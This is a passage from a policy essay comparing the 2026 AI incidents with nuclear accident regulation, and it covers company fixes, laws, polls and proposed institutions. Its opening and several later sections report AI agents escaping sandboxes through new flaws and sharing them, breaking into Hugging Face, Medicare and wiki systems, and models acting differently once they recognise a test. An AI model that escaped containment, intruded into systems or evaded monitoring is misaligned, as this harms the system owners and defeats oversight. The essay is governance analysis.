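The evidence is stronger that agents can now do more serious harm. Claude used basic techniques to get into its victims' systems through a connection someone had left open. OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown flaws to get out of their sandbox, and they shared what they found with each other.

Models may be behaving this way less often. Anthropic simulated its worst case and found that the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. However, the newer models' output always correctly identified the environment as a simulation first, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

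Disclosure has certainly increased, and a failure could probably do more damage now. The number of incidents is a poor measure of either change, as it was for reactors after 1979.

### What the companies changed

Most of the companies' fixes address something specific that went wrong, as the NRC's requirements did after Three Mile Island. OpenAI isolated the research model that had led the intrusion and paused part of the training of models meant for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold at the end of August. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

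*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's changes. The company stopped its hacking tests until it had installed a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asked outside testers to confirm that a sandbox is sealed, that each exercise has a solution, and that the prompt specifies which systems are off limits. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

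The AI industry shared this lesson faster than the nuclear industry did in the 1970s. Babcock & Wilcox did not pass on the warning from Davis-Besse in 1977, whereas Anthropic was searching its files two days after a competitor's announcement. Communication inside OpenAI was closer to the Babcock & Wilcox case, since a team saw the warning signs in May but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

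Some of the tightening had causes other than the incidents. In April Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, because its new Mythos model was powerful enough to attract serious attackers and its own use of agents was growing. That month it also froze changes to its training tasks after its checks fell behind. OpenAI attributes its stricter safeguards partly to the incident and partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra. Similarly, Three Mile Island explains only part of the growth of the NRC's rulebook.

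The change most likely to last is that AI companies have begun to give outside researchers internal access. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of OpenAI's models in August, and in September Anthropic announced an eight-week METR investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. Both companies then moved toward a standing arrangement. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups that allow OpenAI to remove confidential information and ask for delays.

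METR's evaluators are there by agreement with the company, so METR is closer to INPO than to the NRC, and INPO needed the NRC's backing to deal with Peach Bottom. The evaluators somewhat resemble the resident inspectors whom the NRC keeps at every American reactor, but those inspectors work for a regulator that can close the plant, and the company cannot refuse them.

### Rules that came before the incidents

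On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive barring every foreign national from Anthropic's two most capable models. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers worldwide until July 1. *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), dated June 13, complained that Australia had received no notice. The directive was the harshest action any government took against an AI model during the year. Officials acted because of what the models could do. Anthropic's intrusions cannot have prompted the directive, because the company did not learn of them until late July.

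On June 22, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a security flaw and its use by attackers. Their warning, published by Australia's ASD as *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), mentions no accident.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, one of the two main laws on reporting AI incidents, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

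SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It might fall under the deception category, but a company could dispute that.

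The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that is when most of these incidents happened. The model that led the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. (GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, played a smaller part, so the exemption may not cover the whole event.)

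In September 2026 OpenAI nevertheless sent EU regulators an incident report about the German wiki, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). The filing does not prove that the law required one, since a company under scrutiny may report voluntarily. The report came months after the wiki's moderators began removing the agents' pages. OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting attacks by "escaped AI agents" (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026).

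Legislators based both laws on forecasts of what AI might do, which nuclear regulators seldom did. This meant that reporting duties existed before the first well-known AI accident. But the drafters had expected released models to cause deaths, and instead the first accident involved unreleased models breaking into computers.

### Australia's rapid review

In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) told a Senate committee that existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach to AI. By November it was planning a dedicated regulator.

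The Medicare breach explains only part of that change. After the Hugging Face announcement, Scimex, an Australian science news service, published a comment noting that the prime minister had unveiled a new Office of AI days earlier. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that when the Medicare news broke, the government was already talking tougher and preparing AI laws to start in 2027.

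Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and commissioned a rapid review by government agencies. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Pearlman reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 and described new precautions, but Altman did not attend.

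On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents, quotes several of them in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Officials are to "consider" requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a set time. They are also to explore legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses, and to consider a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by models they developed.

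Albanese went further than the recommendations. The planned regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break mandatory safety standards, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister justified the legislation by treating the breach as a warning shot, conceding that its direct effects were minor but saying that a similar breach elsewhere might be more serious.

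None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date, and the bill is due in 2027. The government has kept the review secret. It is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for it.

Other critics want the plan to go further. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argues that AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them and that their leaders should be criminally liable. The Australian Computer Society asks where the government will find people able to test advanced models. That is a fair question, since the Australian regulator would oversee companies based mainly in the United States.

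The recommendation on near misses deserves more attention than it has had. If Australia protects companies that report near misses, other developers may learn more from those incidents than reactor operators learned from one another's.

### Letters and bills in Washington

Two days after Meta's announcement, several American senators wrote to the company that the country "cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before setting federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). Congress has passed no such rules.

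Most of the bills came from people who already wanted them. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal evaluation of advanced models. A year later, after the first disclosures, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Neither proposal has become law. In Kingdon's terms, specialists and advocates had solutions ready and the incidents drew attention to the problem, but political conditions did not favor passing the bills.

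International control is even further off. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He spoke ten months before the Hugging Face incident, so this was the US starting position rather than a reaction. Like the fallout from Chernobyl, the AI incidents crossed borders. An American company's agents entered government systems in Australia and took over pages on a German website. But the incidents have produced no treaty draft comparable to those the IAEA had ready five months after Chernobyl.

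### Polls and the midterms

The best-timed American survey is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, soon after the Medicare news. It found 73 percent of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The same series has no earlier figure for comparison. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found 46 percent concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race, but the 27-point gap can't be read as a rise because "threaten" is a milder word than "end" and the two pollsters reach people in different ways.

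In a September Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 percent thought the opposite, little changed from March, before any of the disclosures. The simplest explanation is that the question was about daily life, and an agent breaking into a website for programmers doesn't affect most people's daily lives, though people may instead have been getting used to bad news about AI. American views of reactor safety also barely changed after Three Mile Island.

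Support for regulation is high and may have risen a little. In spring 2025, Gallup found 80 percent in favor of government rules on AI safety and data security, even if they slowed progress. Quinnipiac later found 86 percent in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The questions differ enough in wording to explain the 6-point gap. Demand for stricter nuclear rules jumped after Three Mile Island, but a similar jump could not happen here because support was already so high.

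Asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of the public chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted development to slow down.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026. AI was more prominent than in any earlier campaign, but candidates talked mostly about jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. Groups that campaigned for AI safety did well, and those funded by the industry did poorly. The results make federal AI legislation more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. They are weak evidence that the incidents influenced voters, who had several other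 reasons to be unhappy with AI and with the party in power.

### The increment test, country by country

By early December 2026 it was hard to find a binding rule anywhere that owed its existence, timing or strictness to an AI incident.

| Place | In force | Proposed | Role of the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No new duty on AI companies | Regulator, compulsory notification, penalties, possible criminal offense | Strong for notification; AI laws were already planned |
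| United States | No federal duty to report | Federal testing and disclosure rules; ban on superintelligence | Prompted letters and hearings of the case, no law |
| California | SB 53 reporting duties since January 2026 | No change attributed to the incidents | None, the law came first |
| European Union | AI Act reporting duties since August 2025 | No change attributed to the incidents | None on the law; one report under scrutiny |

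Australia's proposals on rapid notification and independent checks come closest to an incremental tightening. They respond directly to OpenAI's twelve-week delay and will count as an increment if parliament passes them in roughly their present form. The companies' voluntary changes took effect much sooner and are more clearly linked to the incidents. They should not be dismissed merely because no legislature required them, since INPO was also voluntary and proved to be among the most durable results of Three Mile Island.

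The four and a half months between OpenAI's first disclosure and early December are far too short to judge whether the official responses will last. The NRC voted against requiring plants to protect backup equipment from recalculated hazards nearly eight years after Fukushima. Public opinion over a few months can be just as misleading, as the early Dutch rebound after Chernobyl was.

Several of the companies' emergency measures have already ended. Anthropic resumed its hacking tests once the new precautions were in place, and OpenAI has been restarting its paused research in stages. It matters more whether the companies keep the conditions attached to restarting when a competitor is about to release a better model, and none of them has yet had to keep those conditions for a full year.

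## Arguments for and against the comparison with AI

Writers compare AI with nuclear technology for several purposes, some of which need a closer resemblance than others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison can supply useful concepts, warn against plans that failed and make bold proposals thinkable, even where the technologies differ. Forecasting requires a closer resemblance. If accidents tightened nuclear rules because of features that AI lacks, nuclear history is a poor guide to how AI incidents will affect regulation.

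### Rules built one incident at a time

Optimists predict that AI incidents will lead to additional rules, as reactor accidents did. They can point out that WANO grew out of INPO and that the 1986 treaties grew out of voluntary guidelines. Governments accepted these measures gradually, though they would have rejected them all at once in 1979.

The events of 2026 give this view some support. AI companies tightened their tests within weeks, and Australia went from relying on existing law to planning a regulator. *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, citing recent cyberattacks by AI models. Amodei had worried about AI for years, though, so his statement is weak evidence about people who were not already worried.

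The nuclear record also weakens the case for optimism, because the rules adopted after one accident seldom reached the place where the next one happened. The Soviet Union largely ignored Three Mile Island, and Japan had most of the right institutions on paper. Gradual tightening worked best at preventing the same failure from recurring in the same country. If each serious AI incident is of a new kind, or happens at a different company under a different government, the rules adopted after one may do little to prevent the next.

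Some people who expect warning shots want to decide in advance which events will count and what should follow, so that officials have less room to explain an incident away. Hatz cites a similar proposal that developers decide beforehand which events they must report. Defining such events in advance is sensible but harder than it sounds. California's legislators did so, and the Hugging Face intrusion barely fits their definition of a critical incident.

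### Dulled or misread

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who already doubts the danger can call it a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and when later models behaved similarly, hardly anyone considered it news.

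A campaigner for a pause in AI development describes how even a deadly AI incident might fail as a warning. Suppose an AI system lets several thousand intensive-care patients die because it calculates that this will minimize costs and suffering. The first hospitals to notice report a power cut or a bad software update, and their lawyers prefer whichever explanation protects the hospital. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the next such story worries people less. On this view, an incident works as a warning only if people already understand the danger, so advocates have to persuade them beforehand instead of waiting for an incident.

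Gwern's argument applies equally well to Three Mile Island, where its conclusion would have been wrong. Defenders of the industry played down that accident, but the NRC and the utilities acted anyway. A warning shot only has to convince the people with the power to change something, and they may be easier to convince because they see the technical evidence. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face intrusion a warning shot.

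The pessimists have a stronger case when incidents are small and ambiguous, like the 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse. Airlines, too, seem to have learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious. A published investigation can make the danger clear, so who investigates AI incidents may matter as much as how severe they are.

### The fear of a costly ratchet

Critics of nuclear regulation agree that accidents cause rules to accumulate, but they worry about the effects. After an AI model escapes its sandbox, a legislature may require a testing method that companies stopped using a year earlier. Small developers may be unable to afford the paperwork that large ones can. The public hears about each incident but never about the medicine or software that a rule prevented. Researchers disagree about how much regulation added to the cost of reactors, but even the lower estimates are not trivial.

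Tightening rules should usually cost less in AI than in nuclear power. Reactor owners sometimes had to break up finished concrete to meet a new requirement, whereas an AI company can change its monitoring once and apply the change to every copy of a model it runs. It can't do this for copies that others have downloaded. A rule that slows the training of new models could also be very expensive because of the delay itself.

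Nuclear rules have also been easier to loosen than Cohen's image of a ratchet wrench implies, and AI companies have helped to loosen them. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the companies' claims about urgent energy needs have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider established principles, including the ALARA rule on radiation doses. If AI companies have that much influence over nuclear regulators, they can probably influence their own regulators too.

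In nuclear-news' *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), the journalist Matt Stoller argues that AI risks are manageable if courts apply ordinary law on negligence and criminal fraud to the people who build the systems. This avoids having to guess the right technical rule in advance. American courts also judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is common, so even a voluntary safety standard can count against a company that ignores it. But a negligence suit normally needs a victim with substantial losses, and the intrusions of 2026 produced few such victims. After a catastrophe, losses might far exceed what any company could pay, as TEPCO's victims found.

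### Hostages of one another

In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj says that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. Bhardwaj thinks they could follow reactor operators in regulating themselves, and do so before an accident destroys their credibility.

Besides their shared reputation, reactor operators had financial reasons to cooperate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that an American utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer. Federal law also makes every reactor licensee pay an extra premium after a major accident at any plant, which, as Reddy points out, gives each a stake in the others' safety. Good practice also saved money in years without a major accident. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*,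 an industry official says that recovering from a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A 1998 MIT study found that INPO's work had reduced such shutdowns.

AI companies could copy the nuclear industry's insurance, but they face much stronger competition than nuclear utilities did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws on an economic model in which a company's care depends on what it thinks might bankrupt it. A company that mainly fears a ruinous accident may take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears low profits takes too little. Utilities with regional monopolies were close to the first case. An AI startup that loses money and depends on investors is closer to the second, and if it causes an accident, its competitors share the damage to the industry's reputation.

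Bhardwaj uses "hostages" to describe two situations that create opposite incentives. Reactor operators were hostages to one another's accidents, so they had reason to inspect one another. Bhardwaj adds that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, which makes them hostages to one another's speed. That gives each company a reason to cut its own inspections short.

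The companies also disagree about the danger. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) describes two letters published within four days of each other in July 2026. In the first, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations called for wider use of models that anyone can download and modify. Employees of leading AI companies organized the second, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 people signed. The disagreement continued in late November, when *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX wanted a slowdown and the heads of Nvidia and Meta did not.

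On September 29, the heads of several large technology companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary accord that promised strong internal controls, external audits and board supervision. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement. INPO, by contrast, was backed by the NRC. One source on its history reports that INPO helped remove the executives at Peach Bottom by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

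*Beyond Training* (2026) rates self-regulation as the weakest of four ways to govern AI systems in use, because nobody independent can certify what companies say about themselves. The rating deliberately excludes industry bodies with accredited laboratories or independent auditors, which might do better. It is therefore evidence against a bare promise like the White House accord, but not against an AI version of INPO. Several proposals take this stronger form. RAND's models for AI security include a consortium that certifies companies. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses lessons from aviation and nuclear power to advise existing AI industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

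Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, warns that a joint slowdown by AI companies would require the government to exempt them from antitrust law, which would suit them very well. This objection applies less to shared inspections, because the companies could inspect one another without agreeing on how fast to build.

The oil industry has already tried to borrow the model. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, nuclear officials recommended INPO to the oil companies, and one said his industry knew "we sink or swim together" (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)). A presidential commission wanted a similar body, separate from the industry's lobbyists, but in 2011 the oil industry set up a safety center inside its main lobbying organization.

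### Two checklists for a warning shot

The study that credited the IAEA with the speed of the 1986 treaties also examined the ozone layer and COVID-19. It suggests that a crisis is more likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions hold: a trusted institution can convene states and draft a text, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are aligned, and a workable solution is ready.

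The ozone case shows how the conditions combine. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. When researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment program already had a framework for negotiation, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. States agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. By contrast, after COVID-19, governments disputed the origin of the virus and took more than three years to reach a much weaker agreement on pandemics, which the United States did not join.

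| Condition | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Institution that can draft a treaty | None for AI | None for AI |
| Clear cause | Yes, after OpenAI identified its models | Yes, from OpenAI's records |
| Harm across borders | Limited | Yes, but slight |
| Aligned governments | No | No |
| Solution ready | Partly: better-sealed tests | Partly: rapid notification |

Neither incident has led to a treaty, which is what the five conditions would predict. This is a weak test because the harm was so slight that few people would have expected a treaty anyway. The study also chose well-known crises instead of sampling them, so nobody knows how often all five conditions hold and governments still do nothing.

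The study predicted that attribution would be a serious obstacle for AI, but in these two cases the cause was quite clear because OpenAI kept records, searched them and admitted what it found. A company that did none of these things might never have been identified.

If these incidents do lead to an agreement, it will most likely concern a duty to notify other governments. Australia has much the same grievance over OpenAI's twelve-week delay as Sweden had over Soviet silence, and governments would give up little by accepting such a duty.

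Advocates of halting the development of superintelligence offer a second checklist, for a successful warning shot. The event has to be likely to occur, and early enough to act on. It has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development because of it, and advocates need to have a credible policy ready.

The advocates use two cyberattacks to illustrate what they mean by visceral. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours and drew attention mainly from specialists. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but drivers waited in line for gasoline and the White House got involved. They conclude that AI may well never produce a warning shot that gets an adequate response.

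The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both meet the criterion of attribution, but neither was visceral, since they affected almost nobody's daily life. Neither was very sudden, because the facts came out over weeks. They may have surprised the public but not the specialists who had predicted something similar. It is unclear whether they turned people against AI development. Some politicians proposed a ban on superintelligence, but AI-driven break-ins also create demand for AI-driven defenses. Nobody can yet say whether the incidents came early enough.

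By this checklist, neither incident should have prompted a response, yet Australia is planning a regulator. The mismatch probably arises because the advocates are asking what would stop superintelligence, which is much harder than introducing a reporting duty. Long checklists also tend to encourage pessimism because few events meet every criterion. An event with an 80 percent chance of meeting each of eight independent criteria has only a 17 percent chance of meeting them all. But an event that meets only some of the criteria can still produce part of the response.

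### Where the technologies differ

| Feature | Power reactors | Advanced AI | Likely effect on a ratchet in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Fixed, a few hundred worldwide | Large data centers for training, but models are easy to copy | Weaker once a model spreads |
| Attribution | Instruments can trace a large release | Often depends on a company's records | Weaker unless companies must keep and share them |
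| Harm across borders | Mainly in the worst accidents | Possible in small incidents | Stronger |
| Time between incidents | Years or decades | Weeks or months | Mixed |
| Standing agency | IAEA, since 1957 | None comparable | Weaker |
| Rivalry | Little between utilities | Strong between companies and between states | Weaker |
| First severe accident | Survivable | Disputed | Possibly decisive |

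Developers train the most advanced AI models in enormous data centers, which inspectors could visit much as they visit reactors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calculates that, if past trends continue, a leading training run in 2030 will need 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large reactors. The comparison is weaker once a developer releases a model, because anyone can then copy it, unlike a reactor, and no regulator can order a change to every copy.

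Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear safety in 1986 despite the Cold War, but they were not competing to build the best power station, and a safer RBMK did the United States no harm. AI safety research can also reveal how a rival's system works. Hatz cites a study of American nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that, for the same reason, sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust.

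Frequent incidents give regulators more evidence and more chances to act, but less time to finish one rule before the next incident. The NRC took almost eight years to complete its main rule after Fukushima. An AI rule that took that long might apply to systems that nobody used any more.

The most important difference may be that the world might not survive a first severe AI accident. Nuclear rules tightened mainly after disasters. If the first disaster with a very capable AI system could be final, governments would have to learn from small incidents alone. The nuclear industry handled small incidents worst, including the valve at Davis-Besse, the control rods at Ignalina and the flood at Le Blayais.

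People disagree about how likely AI is to fail in survivable ways first. One reason to expect this is that current models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a system that tried to escape human control might do it clumsily and get caught. Some writers also think the possibility of an accident nobody survives will persuade politicians to act, because their own lives are at stake. They point out that governments took nuclear weapons seriously very early. But the scientists who warned about the atomic bomb largely agreed that it would be devastating, while AI researchers have no such consensus about future systems.

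### A simple model of getting used to bad news

A simple model with hypothetical numbers illustrates why the same public could become either numb or alarmed. In this model, people's reaction to an event equals its severity minus the severity they expected. They expect zero at first, and after each event their expectation moves halfway to that event's severity.

If the first event has a severity of 1, the reaction is 1 and the expectation rises to 0.5. A second event with a severity of 2 then produces a reaction of 1.5, and the expectation rises to 1.25.

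| Severity of four events | Reactions | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Shrinking |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Leveling off near 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1.5, 2.75, 5.375 | Growing |

In the middle row, the fourth event is four times as bad as the first but gets less than twice the reaction. If a new law requires a reaction above 2, incidents that worsen steadily never lead to a law, while incidents that double in severity lead to one on the third event. "Gradual escalation" is therefore too vague to support a forecast, because the result depends on how fast the incidents get worse.

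It also depends on how people perceive severity. If they respond to the steps of the nuclear event scale rather than to the harm each step represents, four accidents at successive levels follow the middle row, even though the last is a thousand times worse than the first.

Time between events reduces numbness. If the expectation also fades by half before each new event, reactions to equal events settle at about two-thirds of the first one instead of shrinking toward zero. This assumption fits the long gaps between reactor accidents better than the monthly disclosures of 2026.

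Rules can still ratchet up when reactions shrink. If each reaction adds rules in proportion to its size and no rules lapse, the rulebook keeps growing in all three rows, but in the top row it never exceeds twice what the first event produced.

The model leaves out who is harmed and who is to blame. It would predict a small reaction to the Medicare breach, which did little damage and became public after a worse incident. Australia reacted strongly because of whose system the agent had entered and how long OpenAI took to report the breach.

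### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, academics, companies and world leaders began proposing an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers three common objections: that governments don't agree on the risks, that inspectors can't watch software as they watch uranium, and that the IAEA has itself been a failure. The paper finds considerable agreement among major governments that advanced AI could threaten national security, but it concedes that scientists have not settled how dangerous future systems will be. Its reply to the objection about inspection is convincing for training, because of the equipment and energy involved.

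Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency is unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). That objection is stronger for models that people can download than for the largest training runs.

"An IAEA for AI" could also mean a body modeled on the agency's compulsory weapons inspections or one modeled on the safety reviews that countries invite it to conduct. Supporters usually mean compulsory inspections. The accident record supports only the invited reviews, since the agency did not gain a right to inspect reactors for safety after either Chernobyl or Fukushima.

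Even a weak agency would be useful to have before a serious accident, as the IAEA was before Chernobyl in 1986. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). If they did, they would begin to create the missing institution on the first checklist. However, the IAEA had almost thirty years before Chernobyl to recruit its experts and earn the trust of both sides.

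### Would a severe accident lead to pooled ownership?

Some researchers want to apply the 1946 plan for international control of nuclear energy to AI. None of the three reactor accidents led governments to consider that plan seriously, but an AI accident might resemble the situation in 1946 more than the one after Chernobyl in 1986. The plan responded to doubts about what the owners of dangerous plants intended, and a meltdown does not raise those doubts. An AI system that can break into foreign networks by accident can also do so on command, and a government that found one in its power grid might have only the owner's word that nobody had sent it. A severe AI accident could therefore make governments fear a hidden weapon.

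That fear was not enough in 1946. According to Hatz, one of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in American dominance. A plan to pool AI development would meet the same suspicion, because it would have to begin while some country was ahead. In addition, private companies own the leading AI systems, and their shareholders would expect compensation. The work Hatz cites also argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and even that treaty left the weapons under national control.

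An AI disaster would make a government more likely to take over the company responsible, as Japan did when it bought a controlling share of TEPCO. Nationalization would make pooling harder, since other countries might respond by starting their own state programs.

Governments are discussing pooling for a different purpose. According to Xinhua, participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI processors to give countries a basic level of computing power. These pools would help more countries use and build AI, but the largest training runs would stay with the companies that conduct them now.
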